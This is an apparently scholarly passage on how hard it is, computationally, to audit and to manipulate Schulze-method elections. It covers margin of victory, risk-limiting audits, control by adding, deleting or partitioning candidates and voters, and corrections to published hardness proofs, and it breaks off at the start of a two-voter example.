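The margin of victory is the smallest number of ballots that someone would have to change to alter the set of winners. The larger it is, the more errors or forged records an election can withstand. It is about half the gap between the top two candidates under plurality voting, but under the Schulze rule it can depend on several pairwise margins and paths at once.

The 45-voter election has a margin of victory of 1. If one of the eight voters who ranked the candidates b e d a c had submitted a d c e b, a would have won alone instead of e. Swapping two adjacent candidates on one ballot can also change the result. If a clerk misreads one a d e c b ballot as a d c e b, c's win over e grows from 3 to 5, and a ties with e. In *The Margin of Victory in Schulze, Cup, and Copeland Elections*, Reisch, Rothe and Schend (2014) suggest counting such swaps instead of whole ballots,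 since this would model accidental errors more naturally.

When one candidate wins alone, any change in the result ends that candidate's sole victory, so finding the margin of victory is the same problem as destructive bribery against the winner. *Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules* (Xia, 2012) established this equivalence for rules that always elect a single winner. It can fail for rules that allow ties. Reisch and colleagues construct a rule that always elects a fixed candidate p together with the winner of a knockout among the others. Stopping p from winning alone requires no bribery, but computing the margin of victory is NP-complete because the knockout winner can change.

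Reisch and colleagues show that deciding whether a Schulze election has a margin of victory of at most k is NP-complete. They derive this from Parkes and Xia's result on destructive bribery, and also give a separate proof that does not depend on the bribery sketch. The second proof uses the vertex cover problem, which asks whether k points in a network are enough to touch every line. They construct an election whose margin of victory is at most k exactly when k points are enough.

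They used this construction to show that deciding whether the margin is exactly k is DP-complete, which is thought to be harder still. The margin is exactly k if some k changes alter the result and no k − 1 changes do. A list of k ballots proves the first condition, but no short proof of the second is known.

The next table compares these results with Xia's for other rules.

| Rule | Computing the margin of victory |
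|---|---|
| Plurality, Borda, Bucklin | polynomial time |
| Minimax | NP-complete, but a fast method gets within a factor of 2 |
| Schulze | NP-complete; Reisch and colleagues left approximation open |
| Ranked pairs, single transferable vote | NP-complete even to tell whether the margin is 1 |

Checking whether one or two altered ballots could have changed a sole winner is easier under the Schulze rule than under ranked pairs. An election officer can do it in polynomial time because the bribery problem is easy when the number of bribed voters is fixed.

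### Auditing a Schulze election

Computational hardness is meant to stop bribers, but Xia notes that it also hinders auditors. In *Fine-Grained Complexity and Algorithms for the Schulze Voting Method*, Sornat and colleagues likewise warn that the robustness of a Schulze election might be difficult to evaluate. An auditor does have complete electronic records of the votes, while a briber usually has to guess what the votes are.

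A risk-limiting audit compares randomly chosen paper ballots with the electronic records. If they match well enough, the audit confirms the result; otherwise, it leads to a full recount. The audit limits the chance of confirming a wrong winner, and it requires fewer ballots when the margin of victory is larger.

An auditor can use a lower bound on the margin of victory instead of its exact value, but may then check more ballots than necessary. For the Schulze rule, the path strengths give such a bound. Changing one ballot moves any margin, and therefore any path strength, by at most 2, so it can reduce the winner's lead over a rival by at most 4. If a sole winner's smallest lead is D, someone would have to change at least D/4 ballots to alter the result. In the 45-voter election the smallest lead is 2, so the bound rounds up to one ballot, which is also the exact margin of victory.

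*Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) shows that a random sample of ballots can give a good estimate of the margin for minimax and for Copeland's rule, which scores candidates by their pairwise wins, even though computing the margin exactly is NP-hard. The result does not cover the Schulze rule.

An auditor does not need the margin of victory when there is a Condorcet winner. According to *Risk-Limiting Audits for Condorcet Elections* (2023), under any Condorcet method it is enough to confirm that the winner beats each other candidate, which takes n − 1 pairwise checks for n candidates. In Debian's vote of August 2026, someone would have had to change at least 28 ballots before the winning option was no longer the Condorcet winner.

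Elections with a majority cycle are harder to audit. The minimax audits in that study mostly ended in a full count when there was no Condorcet winner. For a Schulze result, an auditor could use a sample to test the kind of facts that confirmed e's win in the 45-voter election: every arrow on the path e → d → c → b → a is stronger than 4, and nobody beats e by more than 4. But b beats a by 5 and c beats e by 3. Both margins are only 1 away from the threshold, so confirming them would take close to a full count.

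In *Optimal Posterior E-values with Non-Convex Parameter Sets with Applications to Voting Systems*, Tuynman and Mathieu (2026) developed what they describe as the first statistical tests for a Schulze winner. The tests use e-values, which measure the evidence against a hypothesis. An e-value averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, so a large one is a reason to reject it. A pollster can multiply the e-values from successive samples and stop sampling once the product is large enough to reject the hypothesis.

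Tuynman and Mathieu designed their early-stopping tests for opinion polls and say that auditing is not their purpose, although an auditor would also like to stop early. The tests assume random samples of voters' pairwise preferences and do not compare paper ballots with machine records. Their Schulze test is limited to three candidates.

The obstacle is that the elections a candidate wins do not form a convex set, so a mixture of two of them can have a different winner, as in the earlier example of combining two districts. Tuynman and Mathieu therefore split the possible elections into convex pieces according to the order of their pairwise results. Three candidates give 48 strict orders, which merge into three pieces for each winner. Four candidates give 46,080, and their attempts to merge the pieces for larger elections have not reduced the number much.

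## Adding and removing candidates

The chair can also change the result without touching the voters, by deciding who stands. Suppose that ten people are choosing between a and c, and that c would win by six votes to four. The chair then lets a third person, b, stand, and the ballots are:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | a b c |
| 3 | b c a |
| 3 | c a b |

When b stands, candidate c still beats a by 2, but a beats b by 4 and b beats c by 4. The path from a to c through b therefore has strength 4, so candidate a is the only winner. Without b, c would win, so a chair can decide the winner by letting b stand or keeping b off the ballot.

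Independence of clones doesn't prevent this, because b is not a clone of either rival. Three voters rank c between b and a, so b is not a clone of a, and another three rank a between c and b, so b is not a clone of c. If the chair had instead added a candidate next to a on every ballot, c would have beaten both and still won. Parkes and Xia describe the Schulze rule as immune to control by cloning, but not to control by adding or deleting candidates in general.

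Adding b makes a win and removing b makes c win, so removing b also stops a from winning, and adding b stops c. Rothe's lecture slides, *Wahlsysteme I*, give the general theorem that a voting rule is susceptible to constructive control by adding candidates exactly when it is susceptible to destructive control by deleting them. The same is true with adding and deleting exchanged. The theorem covers only whether an attack can ever work, not how hard it is to plan.

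None of these attacks works against a candidate who beats everyone on the ballot and everyone the chair could add. In Debian's August 2026 vote, removing any of the other seven proposals would have left option 5 the winner.

### Adding candidates to make one win

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick defined this attack in 1992 and let the chair add any number of the spare candidates. Later papers limited the number, to match the other kinds of control, and *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* treats the limited and unlimited versions as separate problems. In both, the chair knows how every voter would rank the spare candidates.

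Parkes and Xia proved that the version with a limit is NP-hard for the Schulze rule. They reduced from the exact cover problem. Each element becomes a candidate who beats c by 4, and each triple becomes a spare candidate. Candidate c beats every triple by 6, and each triple beats its own three elements by 6. Adding a triple therefore gives c a path of strength 6 to each of its three elements.

Take the six elements and six triples from the earlier example on replacing voters, and suppose the chair may add only two of the triples as candidates. Adding 123 and 456 makes c win. Adding 123 and 346 leaves c with no path to element 5, who beats c by 4. But a chair who could add all six triples would make c win without having to work out which ones cover all the elements, so this proof depends on the limit on added candidates.

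Menton and Singh's reduction from 3SAT, outlined earlier, does not, because adding too many candidates also defeats p. Besides the clause candidates and the two spares for each variable x, here called x-true and x-false, it uses two candidates for each variable who are already standing, x′ and x″. A further candidate, a, connects p to the spares. The following margins produce the paths that the argument needs, with every other margin at zero:

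| Comparison | Margin |
|---|---|
| p over a, and a over every spare | 4 |
| each spare over every clause it satisfies | 4 |
| each clause over p | 2 |
| x-true and x-false over x′ | 4 |
| x′ over p | 2 |
| x″ over x-true, x-true over x-false, and x-false over p | 4 |
| p over x″ | 2 |

Through a, p has a path of strength 4 to every spare that the chair adds. Nobody's path to p is stronger than 4, so neither a nor the spares can eliminate p. The other candidates impose three conditions on the chair:

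- **Every clause needs a spare that satisfies it.** The only arrows to a clause candidate with a positive margin come from such spares. Without one, the clause's win over p by 2 eliminates p.
- **Every variable needs at least one spare.** Otherwise p has no path to x′, who beats p by 2.
- **No variable may have both spares.** The path x″ → x-true → x-false → p would then have strength 4, while p's only path to x″ has strength 2.

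If the added spare candidates meet all three conditions, they correspond to a solution of the formula. The strongest path from x″ to p then has strength at most 2, and p is among the winners.

For the formula used earlier to introduce 3SAT, "x or y or not z" together with "not x or not y or z", the chair can add x-true, y-false and z-true. Then p reaches the first clause through x-true and the second through y-false, both with strength 4. If the chair instead adds x-true, y-true and z-false, none of the three beats the second clause, and p loses to it. Adding y-false as well would give p a path to the second clause but also complete the path from y″ to p.

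### Removing candidates to make one win

If there were no limit on removals, the chair could make p win by removing everyone else. Parkes and Xia left open how hard the attack is with a limit. In 2013 Menton and Singh published a reduction from 3SAT in which removing a candidate stands for making a literal true. For a formula with k clauses, the chair may remove k candidates. The election contains:

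- k + 1 identical candidates for each clause
- three literal candidates for each clause, one per literal
- k + 1 identical negation candidates for each pair of contradictory literals, such as x in one clause and "not x" in another
- p, and a connecting candidate a

All the arrows have strength 2. For each clause, a chain leads from the clause's candidates through its first, second and third literal candidates to p. Candidate p beats candidate a, who beats every literal candidate. Each literal candidate beats the negation candidates for the pairs it belongs to, and every negation candidate beats p.

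At the start, p loses to the clause candidates, because they have paths to p and no arrow leads back to them. The chair can remove only k candidates, so it cannot remove all k + 1 copies of any clause candidate and must break each clause's chain by removing one of its literal candidates. Since there are k clauses, the chair removes exactly one literal candidate per clause. But if the chair removes two literals that contradict each other, p loses its only paths to their negation candidates, who then eliminate p. Menton and Singh concluded that p can win exactly when the chair can pick one literal from each clause without a contradiction, which is possible exactly when the formula has a solution.

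Maushagen and colleagues found the flaw in 2024. After the chain is broken, a clause candidate can still reach p through a literal candidate above the break and then one of that literal's negation candidates. This path has strength 2, the same as the chain.

Their counterexample has two clauses, "x or y or not z" and "not x or y or z". Setting y to true satisfies both, so the chair should be able to make p win by removing two candidates. The election has 20 candidates, made up of six clause candidates, six literal candidates, six negation candidates, p and a. Apart from p, the chair can choose among 171 pairs. All but nine fail immediately because they do not take one literal candidate from each clause. Maushagen and colleagues checked the other nine and found that somebody still eliminates p each time:

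| Removed from clause 1 | "not x" removed from clause 2 | y removed from clause 2 | z removed from clause 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | negation candidates for x | clause 2 | clause 2 |
| y | clause 1 | clauses 1 and 2 | clauses 1 and 2 |
| not z | clause 1 | clauses 1 and 2 | clauses 1 and 2, and the negation candidates for z |

Suppose the chair follows the solution in which x and y are true, and removes x from the first clause and y from the second. The second clause's candidates can still reach "not x", which comes first in their chain. From there they reach the negation candidates for x, and then p. The attack fails even though the formula has a solution, so the reduction gives the wrong answer.

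The repair keeps the same candidates and changes only the votes:

| Arrows | 2013 proof | Repair, if a tie counts as winning | Repair, if p must win alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| from clause candidates along the chain to p | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| from p to a, and from a to the literal candidates | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| from literal candidates to negation candidates | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| from negation candidates to p | 2 | 2 | 2 |
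| from a to the clause candidates | none | 2 | 4 |

In the first repaired version, the chain has strength 4 and the detour still has strength 2. The new arrows from a give p a path of strength 2 to every clause candidate. This path matches the detour but is weaker than the chain, so the chair must still break the chain in every clause. Contradictory removals still fail because they leave p with no path to some negation candidates.

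In the counterexample, the chair can now remove x from the first clause and y from the second. The second clause's candidates still have the detour, but p has an equally strong path to them through a. Candidate p also has a path of strength 2 to the negation candidates for x, through "not x" in the second clause, and ties with them. So p is among the winners, as it should be.

The values in the last column of the table turn these ties into wins for p. Once the chains are broken, no clause or negation candidate has a path to p stronger than 2, while p's paths to them have strength 4. The surviving literal candidates may have paths of strength 6 to p, but p has paths of strength 8 to them. Menton and Singh had studied only the nonunique-winner model, so the result for a sole winner was new.

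Menton and Singh agreed with the correction. Maushagen and colleagues quote a December 2023 email in which Menton went through the new arrows and wrote, "Looks good to me!" The 2013 theorem was therefore true, although the error in its published proof went uncorrected for more than ten years.

### Removing candidates to make one lose

A chair who wants p to lose may not remove p, and must instead help some rival r overtake p. Removing candidates can destroy paths but not create them, so the chair has to break every path from p to r that is at least as strong as r's strongest remaining path to p.

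The difficulty is that one candidate can lie on paths in both directions. Consider seven candidates with these margins, where all other pairs tie:

| Comparison | Margin |
|---|---|
| p over a and b | 4 |
| a and b over c | 4 |
| c over d and e | 4 |
| d and e over r | 4 |
| r over c | 2 |
| c over p | 2 |

Candidate p wins because it has a path of strength 4 to every other candidate, and no candidate has a path to p stronger than 2. Removing c would cut every path of majorities from p to r, but it would also cut r's only path of majorities to p, and without c nobody beats p. The chair must remove two candidates to stop p from winning. Removing d and e lets r eliminate p, and removing a and b lets c do so.

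Menton and Singh reduced the attack to a network problem they call path-preserving vertex cut. The input is a network of arrows, two points s and t, and a limit k. The task is to decide whether removing at most k points can eliminate every path from s to t while leaving at least one path from t to s. Without the requirement to preserve a path, this is the ordinary vertex cut problem, which has polynomial-time algorithms.

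To apply this to an election, we let s be p and t be a rival r, keep only the arrows whose margin is at least some chosen value, and look for a cut. If removing candidates can let r overtake p, trying every rival and every margin will find a cut that does so. A polynomial-time algorithm for path-preserving vertex cut would therefore also find the attack in polynomial time. Menton and Singh gave a similar reduction for destructive control by adding candidates, which starts with all the spare candidates in the election and allows only them to be removed.

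In the June 2012 first version of their preprint, Menton and Singh claimed that destructive control by deleting candidates and by adding candidates can both be solved in polynomial time. They removed the claims from all later versions, and their 2013 paper lists both problems as open.

*Directed Reachability-Preserving Minimum Edge Cut* (2026) proves that a related cut problem is NP-hard, even in planar networks without cycles. The problem is to find a minimum set of arrows to remove so that one point can still reach a second point but can no longer reach a third. Path-preserving vertex cut differs because it removes points instead of arrows and has only two fixed points. Even a proof that path-preserving vertex cut is NP-hard would not settle the election problem, because Menton and Singh's reduction shows only that planning the attack is no harder than finding the cut, and it may be easier.

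### The 2024 algorithm

Maushagen and colleagues returned to destructive deleting with a polynomial-time algorithm for the nonunique-winner model, in which p must lose outright. The algorithm goes through the rivals one by one, skipping any rival r whom p beats directly by more than the strength of r's best path to p. For each remaining r, it finds all the paths from p to r that are stronger than r's best path to p. It then deletes the candidates on those paths who beat r directly, if the limit on deletions allows. If p still wins, it repeats this step until it has no deletions left, then moves on to the next rival.

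The algorithm works in the seven-candidate election with a limit of two. It removes d and e for r, and a and b for c.

The chair need only consider candidates who beat r directly because, if r overtakes p after some removals, other candidates overtake p too. Suppose r then has a path of strength t to p, and every path from p to r is weaker. Any candidate z with a path of strength at least t to r can reach p through r with strength at least t. Candidate p cannot reach z with strength t, because p could then reach r through z with strength t. So z also overtakes p. The chair can therefore work back from r towards the removed candidates until reaching someone whom a removed candidate used to beat directly.

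Several candidates may be in this position, each having lost to different removed candidates. The proof dismisses this case by claiming that the chair could then have removed fewer people, since removing only those who beat one of these candidates would be enough for that candidate to overtake p. This step is wrong, as an election with eight candidates shows:

| Comparison | Margin |
|---|---|
| p over g and h | 4 |
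| g over 1 and 2 | 4 |
| h over 3, 4 and 5 | 4 |
| each of 1 to 5 over the next two, counting in a circle | 4 |
| each of 1 to 5 over p | 2 |

All other pairs tie, and p wins. A chair who may remove two candidates should remove g and h. Then p beats none of the remaining candidates, and all five numbered candidates eliminate p.

The algorithm misses this attack. It skips g and h as rivals because p beats both of them by 4, while their paths back to p have strength 2. Each numbered candidate loses directly to three others who lie on strong paths from p. Candidate 1, for example, loses to g, 4 and 5. The algorithm would have to remove all three, which exceeds the limit. The same happens for 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the algorithm reports that the attack is impossible. If only g is removed, p still reaches 1 through h and 4, so 1 does not overtake p, contrary to what the proof claims.

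The algorithm therefore does not show that destructive deleting takes polynomial time. Unless someone repairs the proof, the question is still open, as it was for Menton and Singh in 2013. In a small election, the chair can still find a successful attack, if one exists, by trying every permitted set of removals.

### Ending a sole victory

In the unique-winner model, the chair only has to stop p from winning alone, which can take fewer removals. In the seven-candidate election, removing c leaves p tied with d and e, so the chair needs only one removal instead of two.

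Maushagen and colleagues did not claim that their algorithm works in this model. They give an election in which a chair who may remove two candidates cannot make the winner, d, lose outright but can leave d tied with another candidate, c. Neither of the two candidates the chair must remove beats c directly, so a search limited to candidates who do would not find them.

The argument for working back from the rival also fails when the rival only ties. Suppose that after the removals, the strongest paths between p and r have strength t in both directions, and z has a path of exactly strength t to r. Candidate p may have a path to z stronger than t without having a stronger path to r through z, because the part from z to r has strength only t. So z can lose to p even though r ties with p, and the chair cannot replace r with a candidate closer to the removed ones.

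### Replacing candidates and meeting exact numbers

A chair may have to keep the number of candidates fixed. If the rules require a shortlist of six, for instance, the chair can leave someone off only by putting someone else on. Control by replacing candidates and exact control by adding and deleting them work the same way as the corresponding types of voter control.

Requiring the chair to add an exact number of candidates can make an attack impossible. In the ten-voter election, a chair who favours a succeeds by adding b. Suppose there is a second spare candidate, d, who beats a by eight votes to two. A chair who may add up to two candidates can still add only b. But if the chair must add exactly two, d has to be included, and a loses because d's win over a has strength 6 and no path from a is stronger than 4.

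When the numbers are exact, it also matters whether the chair can remove a candidate they have just added. This makes no difference under upper limits, because the chair can leave that candidate out from the start. Maushagen and colleagues do not allow such removals because they consider them unrealistic.

Constructive control by replacing candidates and constructive exact control are NP-complete for the Schulze rule, in both winner models. The proof uses insensitivity to bottom-ranked candidates, which means that adding a candidate whom every voter ranks last doesn't change the winners. The Schulze rule has this property because such a candidate is outside the Smith set, and adding a candidate outside the Smith set never changes the winners.

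This lets us turn any election in which the chair may delete up to k candidates into one with exact numbers. The reduction adds k candidates whom every voter ranks below the original ones, and puts all the spares at the bottom of every ballot. If the chair can make p win by removing three candidates but must remove five, the chair also removes two of the bottom-ranked ones. The chair then adds the required number of spares, which does not affect the result. If the chair cannot make p win by deleting up to k of the original candidates, deleting or adding bottom-ranked ones does not help either. The exact attack is therefore at least as hard as ordinary deleting.

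In a 2015 paper, Andrea Loreggia and colleagues proved that if constructive deleting is NP-hard under a rule with this property, constructive replacing is too. Applying this result to the Schulze rule relies on the theorem about constructive deleting, so the application also needed the 2024 repair.

The same padding would transfer NP-hardness from destructive deleting to the destructive attacks with exact numbers, but nobody has proved that destructive deleting is NP-hard for the Schulze rule. Parkes and Xia had proved this for ranked pairs with a fixed tie-breaker, so Maushagen and colleagues could settle the destructive cases for that rule as well.

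### Combined attacks and groups of candidates

A chair may be able to both add and delete candidates, with a separate limit on each. The constructive version is NP-hard for the Schulze rule because it includes the case in which one of the limits is zero, which is itself NP-hard. For the same reason, a destructive attack that combines candidate changes with bribery or with adding or deleting voters is NP-hard. Maushagen and colleagues could classify every combination of these attacks except destructive adding and deleting of candidates.

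They reduced this case to a variant of path-preserving vertex cut. The network starts with all the spare candidates in it, each labelled. The cut may remove up to a given number of unlabelled points, which represent deleted candidates, and must remove at least a given number of labelled points, which represent spares the chair leaves out. The complexity of this variant is unknown.

They also considered candidates who can enter or leave only in groups, such as the members of a joint list. The chair cannot remove a member who blocks a path without also removing the others, who may be on a path that the chair needs. An attack that is hard with individual candidates is also hard with groups, since every group could have just one member, but an attack that is easy with individuals can become hard. For the Schulze rule, the destructive group attacks reduce to a cut problem in which each point has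 a colour and the cut must include all the points of a colour or none. The complexity of this cut problem is also unknown.

### The cases that remain open

The table below covers the main attacks on the candidate list. All of them are NP-complete under ranked pairs with a fixed tie-breaker, in both winner models.

| Attack under the Schulze rule | Constructive | Destructive |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | NP-complete | open in both models |
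| Deleting | NP-complete | nonunique-winner model: polynomial time according to the 2024 paper, but the algorithm fails on the eight-candidate election; unique-winner model: open |
| Replacing | NP-complete | open in both models |
| Exact adding and deleting | NP-complete | open in both models |

Nobody appears to have published a solution to the open cases or a correction to the 2024 algorithm. *Navigating the Complexity Landscape of Nominee Selection in Schulze Voting* (Cechlárová, Rothe and colleagues, 2026) still cites the 2024 paper as the recent work on control. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* establishes new equivalences for the Schulze rule, but only for attacks that split the voters or the candidates into parts.

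## Primaries, party nominations and elections held in stages

A chair who cannot add or remove anyone can still change the winner by choosing which candidates meet first. In the eight-voter election, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, and a single count leaves a and b tied for first place. If two of the candidates instead meet in a primary and the winner faces the third, the third candidate wins. For example, a beats b in a primary but then loses the final to c. A chair who favours a can therefore start with b and c, and one who favours b can start with c and a.

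In the literature on elections, this is control by partition. The chair divides the candidates or the voters into two groups, holds first rounds, and sends the survivors to a final in which everyone votes. There are three versions:

- In a partition of candidates, one group holds a first round and the other has a bye, which takes all its members straight to the final.
- In a runoff partition of candidates, both groups hold a first round.
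- In a partition of voters, each group of voters holds a first round with all the candidates on the ballot.

The groups can be of any size. Voters keep the same preferences throughout, so each round uses the original ballots with any candidates not in that round removed.

If a first round ends in a tie, the rules can promote all the tied winners or eliminate them. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick did not address ties when they defined these attacks in 1992. *Anyone but Him*, the paper that introduced destructive control, added both options and showed that the choice can change how hard an attack is to plan. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton (2012), in *Search versus Decision for Election Manipulation Problems*, argue that ties should be treated the same way in both rounds. Promotion would then be paired with the nonunique-winner model and elimination with the unique-winner model, but researchers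 still study all four combinations.

### Stopping a candidate by splitting the candidates

Candidate e won the 45-voter election, although c beats e by 24 votes to 21. A chair who wants e to lose can put only c and e in a first-round group, where c eliminates e. If a, b and d go straight to the final, a wins it against b, c and d. If a, b and d hold their own first round, b wins that round and then loses the final to c.

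Menton and Singh show that this attack is always easy to plan. Suppose first that ties promote and the chair wants to keep p out of the set of winners. If some rival q beats p head to head, the chair puts p and q in one group and everyone else in the other. With two candidates, the Schulze rule is a simple majority vote, so q eliminates p.

The attack cannot work if no candidate beats p head-to-head, because p is then a weak Condorcet winner and remains one in any smaller set of candidates. Under the Schulze rule, every weak Condorcet winner wins or ties for the win, so p survives any first round and wins or ties in the final.

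If a tie eliminates all the tied candidates, a rival who only ties with p is enough to stop p from winning, because a first round between the two removes both. Only a Condorcet winner is safe then.

The chair therefore only has to read p's row in the table of pairwise counts, which takes 19 comparisons in an election with 20 candidates. The check also identifies the rival to use. Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that, if factoring large numbers is hard, as cryptographers believe, then under some other voting rules a chair can quickly find out whether a successful partition exists but cannot quickly find one.

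The argument does not use path strengths, so it applies to every Condorcet method that always elects every weak Condorcet winner. Menton and Singh name minimax, ranked pairs and the version of Copeland's rule that gives a full point for a tie. A version of ranked pairs that always elects a single winner cannot elect two weak Condorcet winners, but the test still works if a tie counts as a defeat whenever the tie-breaker would decide it against p.

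This attack is easier to analyse than destructive control by deleting candidates, because the chair can set aside everyone except p and one rival.

An organisation can prevent the attack by fixing the stages in advance. *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* (Schlotter and Cechlárová, 2025) cites Foley's proposal to use a Condorcet method in primaries and then hold a general election between the top two candidates. The chair then has no groups to choose, and a Condorcet winner of the primary also wins the final if voters do not change their minds.

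### Different attacks that are the same problem

Researchers often compare voting rules by how many of the 22 standard kinds of control each rule resists. In Menton and Singh's table, which uses the nonunique-winner model, the Schulze rule resists 15 and is vulnerable to four, with three unresolved. Fallback voting, which combines approval voting with rankings, resists 20.

The Schulze rule's four vulnerabilities are destructive partition and destructive runoff partition of candidates, each under the two ways of treating ties. But Hemaspaandra and colleagues had noticed that these two attacks are the same problem under every voting rule. When ties promote, either attack succeeds against a candidate p exactly when some set of candidates includes p but p is not among its winners. If such a set exists, the chair can eliminate p by making the set a first-round group. Conversely, if p loses, the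 candidates in the round where it loses form such a set. When ties eliminate, the same argument works for sets in which p does not win alone.

"The same problem" means only that both attacks can stop p in exactly the same elections. The attacks may produce different winners, as in the 45-voter election.

The list has 20 problems when each is counted once. The Schulze rule resists 15 of them and is vulnerable to two, while fallback voting resists 18. If the number of voters is odd and nobody ranks candidates equal, there are no pairwise ties. Both problems to which the Schulze rule is vulnerable can then also be solved by checking only whether any candidate beats p.

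Counting the unique-winner model separately doubles the list to 44. When tied candidates are eliminated, the four destructive candidate partitions (two in each winner model) are all the same problem, which makes six identical pairs. When tied candidates advance, the two in the nonunique-winner model are also identical, which makes a seventh pair. Carleton, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2022), in *Separating and Collapsing Electoral Control Types*, proved that no other pair is identical under every rule. They also point to earlier papers in which researchers had proved the same result twice without realising it.

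More pairs of control types can coincide under a particular rule. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (revised August 2026) shows that two more attacks on the Schulze rule, destructive partition and runoff partition, succeed exactly when p is not a Condorcet winner. This result applies when ties promote and the chair only has to stop p from winning alone.

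The new step in the proof concerns a candidate p who loses to nobody and ties with some candidate q. The chair puts q in one group and everyone else in the other. Candidate p survives the first round, and anyone who shares first place with p must tie with p head to head. If p beat them, p would have a path of positive strength to them, and no such path would lead back because p loses to nobody. Everyone else in the final therefore ties with p. The strongest paths to and from p then all have strength 0, so p has no stronger path against anyone and cannot be the only winner.

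For example, suppose p ties with q, p beats r by 2 and r beats q by 2. In a single election, p is the only winner because it has a path to q through r. If p and r meet first, p wins that round but only ties with q in the final.

Six of the eight destructive candidate partitions therefore depend only on whether p is a Condorcet winner, and the other two depend only on whether p is a weak Condorcet winner. The first six attacks form 15 pairs, all of which coincide under the Schulze rule. Six of these pairs were already known to coincide under every voting rule, so nine are new.

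Under the Schulze rule, 16 of the 322 pairs of attacks that take the same input coincide, and the exact relationship is still unsettled for two others. Under ranked pairs with a fixed tie-breaker, 62 pairs coincide, because neither the treatment of ties nor the winner model matters when a rule always names one winner. No constructive attack can coincide with a destructive one under any rule, because in an election where p is the only candidate, one of the two goals has already been met and the other cannot be.

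A rule's score on the standard list therefore depends partly on how many of the listed problems are duplicates, and that number varies from rule to rule. An organisation comparing rules would do better to check which attacks its chair could carry out.

### Making a candidate win by splitting the candidates

To make p win, the chair must find a first round that eliminates everyone p cannot beat. Menton and Singh used a reduction from 3SAT to prove that finding such a round is NP-hard, but their margins contain mistakes. The following margins use the same idea and avoid those mistakes.

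As in the reduction for adding candidates, each clause has a candidate, and each variable x has the candidates x-true and x-false. Each variable also has a third candidate, x′, which stops the chair from using both truth values. Candidates a and h are helpers.

| Comparison | Margin |
|---|---|
| h, every clause and every x′ over p | 10 |
| a over h, and h over every x-true and x-false | 8 |
| x-true and x-false over each clause they satisfy | 8 |
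| x′ over x-false, x-false over x-true, and x-true over a | 6 |
| h over every x′ | 4 |
| every clause over a | 2 |
| p over a and over every x-true and x-false | 2 |

All other pairs tie. Suppose first that ties promote.

No path from p is stronger than 2, so p cannot win any round that includes h, a clause or an x′. All of these candidates must be in the other group, and none of them may survive its first round. The candidates for truth values cannot win that round, because h beats each of them by 8 and none has a path to h stronger than 6. Candidate a must therefore win it alone, which requires two things:

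- Every clause beats a by 2, so the group must contain a truth value that satisfies the clause. This gives a a path of strength 8 to it.
- The strongest path from a to x′ has strength 4. If x-true and x-false were both in the group, x′ would have a path of strength 6 to a and eliminate it.

The truth values in the group therefore solve the formula. Conversely, if the formula has a solution, the chair puts the solution's truth values in the first round with a, h, the clauses and every x′. Candidate a is the only winner of that round, and p then beats a and the unused truth values.

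If candidates who tie for first place in a round are eliminated, the chair could also succeed by creating a tie that removes the whole first-round group. To prevent this, we can multiply all the margins by a large number and then adjust them slightly so that they all differ and no pair ties. Every round then has exactly one winner, so the proof covers partition and runoff partition, with either treatment of ties and in both winner models.

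In Menton and Singh's version for promoted ties, x′ does not beat p. The chair can therefore give p and every x′ a bye and put everyone else in the first round. Candidate a wins that round, and p is among the winners of the final whether or not the formula has a solution. Their version for eliminated ties relies on candidate a tying with an opponent who beats a by 4 and whom nobody beats. The corrected margins show that their theorem is still correct.

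### Splitting the voters

A Condorcet winner still wins if the chair splits the candidates, but can lose if the chair splits the voters. In the earlier example of combining two districts, c beats both rivals when all 15 ballots are counted together, but a wins in both the north and the south. If the chair holds a first round in each district, a is the only finalist and wins the election.

Menton and Singh state that planning such a split is NP-hard whether the goal is constructive or destructive, and whether tied winners advance or are eliminated. Their proof for the constructive case with tied winners eliminated starts from a formula with n variables. The candidates are p, a, one for each clause and one for each variable. Each truth value of each variable has one voter, who ranks p above a and above the clauses satisfied by that value. This voter ranks the other clauses and the variable's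 own candidate above p, and the other variables' candidates below p.

A further n voters give p a lead over the clauses but put p behind a and the variables. The chair tries to build a group in which p wins by adding truth-value voters to these n:

| Opponent | p's margin among the n voters | After adding one voter for each variable |
|---|---|---|
| a | −(n−2) | 2 |
| each variable | −(n−4) | 2 |
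| each clause | n | twice the number of chosen values that satisfy it |

If no chosen value satisfies a clause, p only ties with that clause. If the chair chooses both values of one variable and neither value of another, p ties with the first variable. The construction is meant to let p win the group only if the chosen voters represent a solution.

However, the chair can also choose one voter for each of only n−1 variables. Candidate p then beats every opponent by at least 1, whichever truth values the chair picks, so p can win the group even if the formula has no solution. In the proof for promoted ties, a reaches the final and beats p by 2 among all the voters, so p loses even if the formula has a solution.

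In the proof for the destructive attacks, p beats every other candidate in the full electorate, so the chair must stop p in both first rounds. Every voter prefers p to at least one of two opponents, a and b. In the intended split, a stops p in one group of voters and b stops p in the other. In the first group, p's paths to a run through the clause candidates, and the chair must weaken them with voters who together satisfy every clause. In the second, p's paths to b run through the variable candidates, and the chair needs a voter for each variable. The proof leaves part of the ballots unspecified, so it is hard to check that no other split works.

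These constructions make it plausible that splitting the voters is hard to plan, but the proofs are less conclusive than the earlier hardness reductions for bribery and for adding and deleting voters.

### One nominee from each party

Parties also decide who stands in an election. Each party may have several potential nominees, and Schlotter and Cechlárová point out that often none of them is the best choice in every situation, because their chances depend on whom the other parties nominate. Faliszewski and colleagues introduced two questions about a given party:

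- **Possible president:** Can the party's nominee win for some choice of nominees by all the parties?
- **Necessary president:** Does the party have a potential nominee who would win whomever the others nominate?

Both questions assume that every voter's ranking of all the potential nominees is known. Once the parties have chosen, only the nominees remain in these rankings.

Rothe and Woitaschik proved in 2026 that, for the Schulze rule, the first question is NP-complete and the second is coNP-complete. A coNP-complete problem is as hard as an NP-complete one, but the easily checked evidence is for a "no" answer. Here, that evidence consists of one line-up for each of the party's potential nominees, showing that the nominee loses in it.

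### A test for two voters

With two voters, both questions can be answered in linear time, that is, in time proportional to the size of the input. One candidate beats another only if both voters prefer the first, so majorities cannot form a cycle. A nominee is a Schulze winner exactly when no other nominee is above them on both ballots.

Suppose that parties A, B and C have two potential nominees each, and the ballots are:

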